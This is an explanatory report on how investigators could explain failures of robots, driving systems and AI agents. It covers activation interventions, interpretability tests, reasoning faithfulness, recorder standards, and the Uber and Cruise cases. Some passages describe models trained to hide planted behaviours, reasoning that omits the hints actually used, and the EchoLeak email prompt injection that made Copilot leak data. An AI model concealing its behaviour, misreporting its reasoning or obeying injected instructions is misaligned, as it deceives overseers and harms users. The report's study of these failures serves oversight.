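With a working replay, an investigator can rerun the moments before a crash, change one activation, and let the network finish its calculation. In the earlier toy controller example, setting *a* to zero reverses the command, as the flipped bit did, while setting *b* to zero changes it only from −1.13° to −1.33°. The push down therefore came from *a*. In a large network, almost any big change may alter the output, so researchers also try random changes of the same size for comparison.

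Ahmed and colleagues held single features at a high value while a simulated robot worked. In OpenVLA, this raised the share of steps in which the arm moved in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92% for 12 of 14 motion concepts. Random changes had little effect.

On π0.5, the arm moved along the right axis but in the wrong direction. When a feature named for movement in one direction was held high, the share of steps in that direction fell from 36% to 6%. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the reversal to how π0.5 encodes its decisions and say the feature's name is still correct. Even so, an investigator who knew only that the feature correlated with the movement would have blamed it for movement that it reduced.

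Grant and colleagues made much larger changes. They recorded a model's activations during one task and inserted them while the model was given another. π0.5 followed the movements of the first task in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes, but two other models did so only 52% and 57% of the time. A real arm running π0.5 followed the inserted task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. Random changes had the same effect in 1 of 48 trials.

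The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position during the recording. With the recorded activations inserted, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials. The activations encoded a movement to a place rather than to an object, which helps explain why a model that could put a can of soup in a basket dropped it on the floor after someone moved the basket 5 cm. But because the researchers replaced the activations of whole layers, the experiment does not show which particular activations were responsible.

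Interventions on driving models have so far given weaker evidence. Jeon and colleagues altered the activations that represented another vehicle's future position, and the car's plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for one model, 37 of 58 for another and 40 of 64 for a third. They read the plan with a second probe and did not let the car drive, so the effect on its actual path is unknown.

*Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) measured driving plans against an outside standard. Removing three autoencoder features raised a model's overall score from 0.496 to 0.593, though the fair comparison is with 0.524, the model's score without the autoencoder. The new plans kept to the road better but made less progress. Motzkus and Bernhard had chosen the features for their influence on the model's internal scores, so one cannot tell from the improvement what the features meant.

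A feature for a car ahead also influenced the model's estimate of whether it was obeying traffic lights, probably because cars often queue at lights. An investigator who discovered this after a crash would want to test the model at a red light with no other cars.

### When an intervention misleads

Investigators can miss a true cause if the network has a backup. *From Concepts to Actual Causes* (2026) describes a simulated robot that drives at 1 metre a second towards a person 2 metres away. The researchers built the failure themselves, so they knew its cause. One component detects the danger, but a suppressor blocks the signal to brake. A third component acts only when the suppressor is off, and then it keeps the robot moving at half a metre a second.

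A probe detects the danger signal but does not show why the robot failed to brake. Switching off the suppressor does not prevent the accident, because the third component takes over, and the robot still comes within 30 cm of the person after 3.3 seconds. An investigator who ran only that test would conclude that the suppressor played no part. Its role appears only when the investigator also stops the third component from reacting. A controller with 768 activations has about 295,000 pairs and 75 million groups of three to consider.

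An intervention can also produce the right output by a route the network never uses. This example is based on one in the survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026). A network has three activations, *x*, *y* and *z*, and its output is 2*y* + *z*. When there is an obstacle, *x* and *z* are both 1; otherwise both are −1. In normal operation *y* is always 0, so the network responds to obstacles only through *z*.

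| Situation | *x* | *y* | *z* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No obstacle | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| No obstacle, with *x* and *y* each raised by 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

*x* has no effect on the output, and *y* normally carries no information. But a researcher who treats them as parts of one feature will see the output change exactly as it would for a real obstacle, and may wrongly conclude that the network uses this feature to detect obstacles.

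In this example an investigator could notice that *y* had taken an abnormal value, but such checks are unreliable in real networks. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tests them on successful interventions, some of which worked only through pathways the researchers had planted. Scores run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection. On one task with GPT-2, an old language model, a check that compared the changed activations with their nearest normal neighbours scored 0.38. A check that followed the effects further into the network and tested them causally scored 0.83. Even this check makes mistakes, so an investigator should look for agreement among several different interventions.

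### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can measure how often a method is right only by testing it where they already know the answer. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from features they had chosen and trained four kinds of autoencoder on them. Three of the four recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, even though they accounted for about 71% of the variation. On activations from real language models, partly random autoencoders did about as well on standard tests as fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, for example. Such scores are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found anything real. The random comparisons and new recordings that Ahmed and colleagues used are a stricter test, although they cannot show how many features the autoencoder missed.

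*Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) uses artificial scenes in which the researchers know which objects affect the driving planner for bad reasons. One simple method flags an object if its influence changes with the conditions. It caught a billboard that misled the planner only in sunshine, but missed a mailbox that misled it in all conditions. It also wrongly flagged pedestrians, because the planner was rightly more cautious around them at night. The method found 20% of the bad influences, and only 11% of its flags were correct. Flagging at random would have been correct about 15% of the time, since that was the share of bad influences among all cases.

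Most tests of whole investigations use language models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have a hidden behaviour, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and not to admit it. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times and made ten guesses each time. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of the investigations. The best tool, which gave the model batches of text to continue and did not look at any activations, raised this to 58.0%.

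Sparse autoencoders helped little overall. They helped more with one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, where the agent succeeded in 8 of 16 attempts instead of 1, but with three other tools it succeeded in 14 or 15. On models with the strongest training against confession, the agent did slightly worse on average with tools that used the activations than with chat alone.

Even these results may be too favourable. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere, 2026) compared 61 models with planted behaviours and found that success in finding a behaviour depended heavily on how the researchers had trained it in. More realistic training often made the behaviour harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) also found that the training method affected what interpretability tests appeared to show.

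*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examines mistakes that nobody had planted. For example, the language model Gemma misdescribed the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When an AI investigator renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 attempts, so the original names probably misled the model.

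The researchers then gave another AI the original conversation and asked it to predict whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. It did not predict better when it also had access to any of three tools for reading activations, including sparse autoencoders. This was true for the two models studied and for predictors from three companies. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but one tool's output described that part of the prompt as the cause of the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

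This is the most relevant negative result for accident investigation. Most accidents would probably come from something in the input, as ordinary mistakes do, whereas a planted behaviour tends to appear in the activations as something foreign to the conversation. The result is not evidence against interventions, because the predictor could read activations but not change them.

A cheaper method is to change the input and run the model again. Karvonen and colleagues found likely causes by doing this with prompts, at a cost of $1 to $2 per case. Crash investigators with a replay could similarly remove a shadow from a camera image or correct a sensor reading. They would also need a simulator, because a different command at one step changes what the vehicle's sensors measure at the next.

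### Written reasoning as a voice recording

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Investigators could use this text much as they use a cockpit voice recording, because it dates from the time of the event. Researchers call the text faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

The model's reasoning text is also part of its calculation, unlike a pilot's speech, so researchers can cut the text short or insert a mistake and see whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes this method. In another test, researchers add a hint to the question, such as a professor's supposed opinion. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

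*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) summarises several results. In 2025 Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models revealed their use of hints in only 1% to 20% of cases. Young later tested 12 models with downloadable weights and measured faithfulness between 39.7% and 89.9%, which depended more on training method than on model size. In another experiment, training that rewarded only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without making the answers worse.

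Because the range is so wide, an investigator would need a measurement for the particular model and kind of task. Published figures for the newest commercial models are hard to compare. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure faithfulness differently, and Google DeepMind does not report results systematically in its safety framework reports.

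When a model's written reasoning leaves something out, that is especially weak evidence that the model did not use it. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model relied on a hint, and the reasoning does not mention it. If such models mention hints in 20% of the cases where they use them, and never report using one when they did not, the omission lowers the chance only to 44%, while an explicit mention would have raised it to 100%.

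Asking the model afterwards is unlikely to help much, whereas the Eastwind pilots could remember which pedal the captain had pressed. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small language models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. Each model predicted changes in its own behaviour no better than the other model did after training on the same examples. The models had apparently learned patterns in their behaviour and had no special access to its causes.

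Cockpit speech needs checking too. The United States and Egypt agreed that the relief first officer of EgyptAir 990 had said "I rely on God", but they drew different conclusions about the crash. Pilots speak to coordinate their flying, not to explain themselves to investigators, and they leave a great deal unsaid. If a robot's written reasoning includes a sentence stating that the path is clear, investigators can compare it with the camera images. They can then change the sentence in a replay to see whether the robot still moves. If the movement does not change, that sentence probably did not cause it, regardless of what is in the rest of the text.

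### A fixed list or full replay

One option is to copy aviation and agree in advance on a list of internal quantities to record. Engineers might choose 100 named features, test them before the system enters service, and record each one ten times a second. At one byte per value, 25 hours of recordings would take 90 MB, less than a flight data recorder stores. Investigators could then compare the same quantity across many accidents. A fixed list would also make it harder for a manufacturer to choose a convenient interpretation after a crash.

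MIND is the best evidence that such a list could work. Its naming rule roughly corresponds to a parameter's accuracy limit, because it specifies how often a name must be right. On π0.5 in simulation, a monitor that used only named features detected failures as well as one that used all the activations in the same layers, scoring 0.991 against 0.988, where 1 is perfect. It also raised false alarms in 3% of successful attempts, compared with 6% for the monitor that used all the activations.

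However, detecting a failure is easier than explaining it. MIND's written diagnosis gave the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 simulated cases on OpenVLA, and in 3 of 8 on a real robot. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the simulation result to the list of concepts, which did not cover the stages of the task that would distinguish one failure from another. The 737's recorders had the same weakness. They stored what earlier accidents had shown to be important, which did not include the rudder.

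The main argument for full replay is that nobody can know in advance which internal quantity will matter in the next accident. An investigator also cannot rerun a network from a recording of 100 selected features to test a suspected cause. After retraining, engineers would have to find and test the features again, and some might no longer exist.

Replay is the better requirement wherever a recorder can hold the inputs, because investigators could compute any list from an exact replay but could not recover the rest of the network's activations from a list. Defenders of a list can object that a replay explains nothing until somebody interprets it, and that today's methods often fail. But those methods may improve, and a preserved replay would let investigators re-examine an old accident with better ones. A list is most valuable where the recorder cannot hold the inputs, as with many hours of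 raw camera images, or where a hardware fault made the original calculation differ from the replay.

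## Recorder specifications for robots and AI systems, and the simulated accidents that tested them

Researchers and regulators have proposed recorders for robots and AI systems since at least 2017. Most proposals cover inputs and outputs, but none covers a neural network's activations or sets accuracy limits as aviation rules do. One research project has staged accidents with real robots and given the logs to investigators.

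### The ethical black box

In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot should carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder. It would continuously store sensor data and "relevant internal status data". They called it an ethical black box because they considered it irresponsible to use robots among people without one. Their project also wants the law to require it, according to UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*

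Winfield and Jirotka wanted the recorder to help establish accountability and responsibility, which Annex 13 keeps out of a safety investigation. The same log can serve both safety and accountability, but a company that expects it to be used in court has a reason to record as little as the rules allow.

In *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), Winfield, Winkle and colleagues described what a recorder should store on Pepper, a humanoid robot with 25 sensors and 20 motors. Their list includes samples of the camera images and sound, touches on the screen, and the robot's speech, battery level, Wi-Fi status and position in the room. It also includes both the commands to the motors and the actual positions of the joints, which avoids the gap in the data that hampered the 737 investigations.

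Ideally, the recorder would also keep the robot's high-level decisions, the raw audio of each spoken command, and the speech recogniser's transcript. By comparing the audio with the transcript, an investigator could tell whether the command was transcribed incorrectly or the robot did the wrong thing after a correct transcription.

### The draft standard

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft standard for robots that interact with people, such as care robots and toys. One record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a person responsible for it. Another gives the number and dates of the stored data records. The remaining records hold operating data, and new ones overwrite the oldest. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect what the robot does.

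These are the main operating fields.

| Data | Format | Requirement | Suggested interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's clock | Time to the millisecond | Required | Every record |
| Motor command and actual position | Motor number and a value up to ±9999.99 | Optional | 2 seconds |
| Touch and infrared sensors | Sensor number and a value from 0 to 999 | Optional | 2 seconds |
| Camera image | JPEG file | Optional | 10 seconds |
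| User's command and robot's reply | Text | Optional | When they occur |
| Robot's decision | Four-digit code, with a reason if there is one | Optional | None given |

The draft requires only the robot's clock and housekeeping fields, such as the date and a checksum, so a recorder that stored nothing else would comply. Some flexibility makes sense because not every robot has a gyroscope or a camera, but the draft could have required each robot to record data from the sensors and motors it does have.

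The draft also sets no units or accuracy limits. In its example, a wheeled robot turns left to avoid an obstacle on its right. One infrared sensor reads 0.23, another 0.15 and the other six 0.05. An investigator could guess that the first two sensors had detected the obstacle, but could not work out its distance without the manufacturer's scale. The readings also do not fit the draft's format, which has room for only three digits.

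In *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box*, Winfield (2022) called the standard incomplete and asked for comments.

The suggested recording intervals are a more serious problem. An airliner built today records its pitch four times a second, whereas the draft suggests recording a robot's motors and short-range sensors once every two seconds. A robot moving at 1 metre a second could hit someone and back away between records. A neural network that runs 50 times a second would issue 100 commands in that time. Investigators could not replay the network's operation from such a log, and the JPEG images would also lack some of the detail the network had received.

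The decision field suits robots that follow written rules. In the example, it contains a code for the left turn and the reason "obstacle detected", which the program can supply because a programmer wrote a rule about obstacles. A learned controller could log the left turn but would have no such rule to record as the reason. The draft lets the manufacturer leave the reason blank. The manufacturer could instead use a second program to infer a reason from the controller's activations, but would have to test that program as carefully as any other interpretability method.

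An earlier proposal for recording internal state had the same limitation. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) wanted the recorder to store the state of the robot's ethical governor, a component that restricts the robot's choices using rules derived from an ethical theory. Engineers could label that state because they had written the rules.

### European rules

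The second issue of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on machine learning covers systems that assist a person or work in a team with one. In the section on explainability after operations, EASA asks manufacturers to record the data needed to explain how the system behaved and interacted with its user. For accident investigations, the data should be sufficient to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs. EASA leaves the choice of parameters to the manufacturer, while the American rule for flight data recorders lists 91 of them.

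EASA has begun to turn the concept paper, which is guidance, into regulation. It published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA wrote the proposal in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include automatic logging. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

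EASA (2026) also released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and more advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. Recording matters more for such systems because there may be no pilot to interview. An EASA (2026) paper for a September conference still described the third issue as proposed.

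Outside aviation, the AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations and monitor the system in use, and companies must generally keep them for at least six months. The Act specifies what logs must contain at a minimum only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result.

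None of these duties applies yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval under EU law.

### Logs for AI agents

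In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) propose much more detailed records for agents built on language models. They ask for activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools.

Ezell and colleagues illustrate the need for these records with EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the problem after they reported it. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public information whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway.

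An activity log would contain the email as the model received it, the model's written reasoning, and its output. It would also cover the agent's other components, such as any filter that should have caught the email. System documentation and change logs would describe Microsoft's defences before and after the repair. Information about the tools would show what Copilot could do with the mailbox.

Ezell and colleagues separate what a company should put in an incident report from what it should keep in case investigators ask. The report should give the exact version of the model and system and settings such as the random seed, and may include a redacted log. The company should keep the complete logs, a history of changes to the training and software, and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. For a serious incident, it should be prepared to give investigators access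 to the model itself.

These records would bring investigators close to an exact replay. The main omission is the batch size, which Cankaya had to keep the same to get identical results.

Investigators also can't use a log that the company has deleted. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some approved business customers could arrange for it to store nothing. If a company discovered that an agent had started making bad payments six weeks earlier, the first records could be gone, like the voice recording from Alaska Airlines 1282. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer when an agent makes financial decisions or has other access that could cause serious harm.

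### How the proposals compare

The table compares what the American rule for flight data recorders and each of the newer proposals require.

| Data | Flight data recorders | Draft standard by Winfield and colleagues | EASA's concept paper | EU AI Act | Ezell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Selected | Optional | Yes | Only for biometric matches | Yes |
| Outputs | Yes | Optional | Yes | Not specified | Yes |
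| Internal state | Autopilot modes | Optional decision code | Not specified | Not specified | Written reasoning |
| Model version | No | Optional, for the robot as a whole | In design records | In technical documentation | Yes |
| Human actions | Yes | Optional | Yes | Only for checks of biometric matches | Yes |
| Accuracy limits | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Sampling rate | Yes | Suggested | No | No | Every input and output |

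The lack of accuracy limits matters little for an agent that works with text, because a log can copy a prompt exactly, but it matters more for robots. If a care robot's log shows a person 40 cm away, an investigator needs to know whether the sensor could have been off by 1 cm or 30 cm.

Investigators can recompute activations if they have the weights and every input, so omitting activations from the record is less serious than it looks. But they would have neither the weights nor a complete record of the inputs from a robot that follows only the draft standard.

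### Staging an accident

Winfield, Jirotka and their colleagues in Bristol and Oxford tested their recorder in RoboTIPS, a project that began in 2019. *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020) describes a plan to stage an accident in a mock flat and give investigators a day to explain it from the robot's log and witnesses' accounts. One of the researchers' questions was how much of a robot's interaction with people the log needs to contain.

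The team used people instead of a computer simulation because an investigation relies partly on witness accounts, which dummies and virtual humans cannot provide. When the pandemic closed the laboratory, Webb, Dumitru and colleagues asked volunteers to play witnesses in online interviews instead (*Role-Play as Responsible Robotics*, 2021).

The first scenario, from a 2020 paper by Winfield and colleagues, is a fictional investigation of an accident involving a care robot. A neighbour finds Rose, an elderly woman, on the floor. Her robot is wandering nearby and has not called for help. The log shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the flat's central hub, and the investigators infer that a cleaner's disinfectant has damaged its sensors.

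The fictional investigators use why-because analysis, which links each event to its possible causes and tests each link by asking whether the event would still have happened without the cause. They conclude that the robot did not cause the fall. Repairing its sensors would not have been enough to raise the alarm, because the call for help also depended on the hub. They therefore recommend a backup connection through the mobile phone network. The example explains the method clearly, but it is not evidence that the method works, because the researchers invented both the accident and the log.

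In April 2022 the team acted out the scenario with a real Pepper robot and two investigators who did not know the circumstances. It repeated the exercise in July with other volunteers. According to RoboTIPS, both pairs of investigators worked out the robot's role.

The second scenario, in June 2023, involved a girl who had become emotionally dependent on a robotic dog. A software virus then changed the dog's behaviour. For ethical and practical reasons, the team staged the investigation but not the harm to the child. The investigators used the log and witness accounts to identify why the dog's behaviour had changed.

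### The exoskeleton accident

The team's third scenario, in February 2024, involved an exoskeleton, a powered frame worn on the arms to help with lifting. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes the event in detail.

The exoskeleton weighs 6.2 kg, and its elbow motors help the wearer carry up to 6 kg. It has sensors that measure electrical activity in the wearer's arm muscles. Once a second, the device sent 12 values over Bluetooth to a laptop:

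- readings from the biceps and triceps of each arm (four values)
- the control system's decision signal for each elbow motor (two values)
- the position, torque and temperature of each elbow (six values)

Volunteers played a warehouse worker called Paul, who wore the exoskeleton, and Mike, his co-worker and supervisor. Others played a second supervisor, a senior manager, a paramedic and a representative of the manufacturer. Only the volunteer playing Paul knew the whole story in advance. The others knew their own roles and made up their lines. The two investigators arrived after the accident and knew only what type of robot it involved.

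In the story, Paul and Mike argue while shelving boxes, and Mike falls and hurts his back. Mike accuses Paul of using the exoskeleton's strength to push him. Paul denies it and says Mike was trying to throw him off balance. Mike goes home, and Paul ignores advice to take a break and carries on without waiting for another supervisor. A box then falls on Paul's face, and the second supervisor finds him unconscious.

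Paul later says that the exoskeleton stopped responding and kept him from raising his hands to protect himself. The senior manager suspects Paul was upset and made a wrong movement. The paramedic, who saw only the aftermath, says he couldn't move Paul's injured arm because the exoskeleton was too stiff.

The investigators inspected the scene and the exoskeleton, interviewed everyone, and then examined the log, where all the values had dropped to zero at the time of Paul's accident. They correctly concluded, with high confidence, that the exoskeleton had lost power; the organisers had disconnected it as planned. The investigators also blamed Paul's decision to work unsupervised.

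They could not determine whether Paul had pushed Mike. The log showed no arm movement during the scuffle, which suggested that he had not. But an unplanned fault had kept the muscle-sensor data out of the log, so they had little confidence in this conclusion.

Even working muscle sensors might not have settled the question. With one reading a second, a half-second push would have had a 50% chance of falling between readings. The log also covered only Paul's upper-arm muscles and elbows, so it could have missed a push with his shoulder or body.

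The power loss was also less certain than the paper suggests. Winfield and colleagues call the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence", but later rightly recommend a regular "heartbeat" signal, because a log full of zeros could mean that either the robot or the recorder had failed. Without that signal, the investigators' conclusion depended partly on Paul's account and the paramedic's description of the stiff arm, both of which fit a loss of power.

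The investigators recommended a minimum distance between the wearer and co-workers, and a rule that workers must obey an instruction to stop or wait for a supervisor. They also wanted a design that does not freeze under load when the power fails, and an alarm for failed muscle sensors.

The investigators said afterwards that the log was hard to interpret, partly because their team had no exoskeleton expert. They asked for software that could plot the values or play them back. Airline accident investigators have such tools, as well as help from the manufacturer's specialists. The exoskeleton's log had only 12 values, all labelled. Investigators would need much more help to interpret a neural network's activations, which are far more numerous and have no labels.

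The investigators also thought they should have read the log before the interviews, so they could ask better questions. But they saw a risk in starting with it, because data can be persuasive even when it is incomplete.

### How much the staged accidents prove

None of the project's accounts describes a robot with a learned controller. The team programmed Pepper with a predefined behaviour. The exoskeleton paper mentions that such devices often use machine learning, but does not say that this one did. Investigators could also find the known causes, a virus and a power cut, without explaining how a neural network had reached a decision. The exercises therefore tested the recorder and the procedure, but not that kind of explanation, which is the hardest part of investigating a learned system.

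The investigators' success is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the accident investigation expert Carl Macrae, who led all three investigations (Winfield, 2024, *New paper*), had co-written the 2020 paper that worked through the Rose scenario. His experience in aviation and healthcare made the process more realistic, but he already knew which parts of the robot and the flat were likely to matter, even though the staged version may have had a different cause. The April pilot is better evidence because it had two other investigators.

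Three cases are too few to estimate a success rate. Even if the project's accidents had been chosen at random and investigators had solved all three, the 95% lower confidence limit on their true success rate would be only 37%. The accidents were not a random sample, and the exoskeleton investigation left one of its two questions open.

Winfield and colleagues conclude that the log played a critical role, but they also had no comparison group that tried to solve the same accident without it. Macrae and his colleague might have suspected a power failure from the witnesses alone. A stronger test would give 20 pairs of investigators the testimony, but only half of the pairs the log, and compare their answers with the known cause. To test learned systems, the team could train a controller with a hidden weakness that causes the accident.

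Small exercises are better at exposing design faults, because a single case can be enough. The team learned that a minor fault could keep all the muscle-sensor readings out of the log, and that nobody could tell from the log alone whether the robot or the recorder had stopped working. Airlines discovered similar faults in foil recorders only after real accidents and incidents.

### Writing a list before the accidents

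The usual objection to all these specifications is that nobody yet knows what to record. The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), a collection of engineering practices, describes the ethical black box as hard to design because engineers must first identify what to measure. Charisi and colleagues wanted more research on which data to keep, how often to record them, and for how long. The draft standard's two-second interval suggests this concern is justified.

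Supporters can reply that aviation's lists also began incomplete, and that waiting for a perfect one would have left investigators without recorder data. The 1958 list was too short to explain the 737 crashes, but it helped investigators explain many others, and regulators later extended it.

This is a good argument for starting now, and revision should be cheaper for robots than for aircraft. Adding rudder data to an old 737 meant fitting new equipment while the aircraft was out of service. A robot's computer already handles its sensor readings and commands as digital data, so the manufacturer can often add another reading or command to the log with a software update.

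Aviation's lists of what flight recorders must record improved because the NTSB investigated crashes publicly and kept pressing a regulator that could order changes. The draft standard is voluntary, and no comparable body is responsible for revising it. Winfield and colleagues expect cars, healthcare robots and toys to need separate standards, so there would be fewer accidents to learn from in revising each one.

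The reply is also weaker for internal state, because retraining can make a list of a network's features out of date. A first list should concentrate on inputs, outputs, model versions and human commands, which will keep their meaning after retraining.

Regulators could state only what the log must make possible, as EASA does, instead of choosing the parameters themselves. This suits new technology, but the manufacturer then decides what to leave out, and two manufacturers' logs may be impossible to compare. A sensible compromise would be to require a short fixed list of parameters and ask each manufacturer to show, before its system enters service, that investigators can reconstruct a test failure from the log.

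Recording everything would also avoid the choice, but a care robot's cameras and microphones would be recording people in their homes. The first draft of the robot standard covers only the data and their format, so unlike Annex 13, it has no rules about who may see or hear the recordings. Without such rules, many people would reasonably object to a recorder that kept every image.

Staged accidents could help engineers correct a recorder specification before anyone gets hurt, as the exoskeleton exercise did with the heartbeat signal. Their main weakness is that organisers can stage only failures they have thought of. The missing muscle data, which limited what investigators could conclude, came from a fault nobody had planned.

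## Investigations of real failures of learned systems

Nobody knows the cause of a real failure at first, and the log usually belongs to the company whose system failed, whereas the organisers of a staged accident know its cause and hand over the log. Investigators have still explained a good deal about several real failures, mostly without looking at a network's activations.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator sat behind the wheel. The car logged what its sensors detected, how its software classified each object, and the path the software predicted for it. Uber held this log and supplied it to the NTSB, which investigates selected road crashes as well as air accidents. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation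 Report* sets out the sequence of events.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
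| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

A program needs at least two positions to work out how fast something is moving. Uber's program stored each object's positions, but whenever it changed an object's classification, it treated the object as new and ignored its earlier positions. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers nearly 8 metres, about the width of two lanes, in 5.6 seconds, so Herzberg's positions alone would have shown that she was crossing the road. The software also could not classify her as a pedestrian, because Uber had allowed for pedestrians only near crosswalks.

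The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but took no action for another second, a delay Uber had programmed to prevent hard braking for false alarms. According to *Blind Spot*, a summary of the findings, Uber's developers had also disabled emergency steering and braking because these features behaved erratically. The car was travelling at 43 mph when the delay began and hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Braking hard at once would probably not have avoided the collision, but it could have cut the impact speed to around 20 mph, which most pedestrians survive.

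The safety operator was watching a video on her phone. Fortune (2019) reports that less than five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, and that the unit testing the cars had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, Uber's weak supervision of operators and Arizona's lax oversight of testing as contributing factors. Investigators got this evidence from a camera inside the car, interviews and company records, not from the driving log.

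The NTSB also wanted the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, to make companies submit safety assessments before testing on public roads. NHTSA (2020) replied the following March but did not impose the requirement. In 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving.

The investigation did not establish why the network kept changing its classification of Herzberg. The network's activations might have helped to explain this. But the most urgent repair was to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and engineers could do that without knowing why the classifier was unstable. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. That is weak evidence, because Uber ran the test itself and had revised the software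 knowing exactly what it would have to detect.

The log was informative because Uber's engineers had divided driving into steps and stored a labelled result after each one. Some newer systems use a single network to turn camera images into steering commands. After a similar crash, investigators would have the images and the commands, but no classification or predicted path unless the designers had trained the network to produce one.

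### Cruise and the missing part of the video

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise had video of the whole event, and its employees met state and federal officials the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles later said that Cruise had shown it the video only up to the first stop, and that the department had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted that it had played the full video. The department suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October.

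Cruise hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, and an engineering firm, Exponent, to find out what had gone wrong. In January 2024 the lawyers reported that employees had tried to play the full video, that a bad internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing it properly, and that nobody from Cruise had mentioned the dragging aloud. The engineers found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of staying where it was. A side camera still captured the woman's legs, but the software was not tracking her.

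The lawyers strongly criticised Cruise's leaders, which makes their account more believable than most company-funded reports, although Cruise chose them as investigators. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in a criminal case that it had given federal officials a false report, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

The video showed everything the officials needed to see, so better recording would have made no difference. But they depended on Cruise to play it to them. An air accident investigator takes the recorder and reads it in an independent laboratory, which makes such a dispute very unlikely.

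### Waymo and the school buses

The NTSB is investigating Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, because its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. The investigation opened in January 2026, and the incidents have injured nobody. Drivers must stop for these buses because children may be crossing the road. NHTSA's reporting order covers crashes, so Waymo did not have to report a car that passed a bus without hitting anyone. Cameras on Austin's buses recorded many of the incidents, and these recordings, unlike Cruise's video, were outside the company's control.

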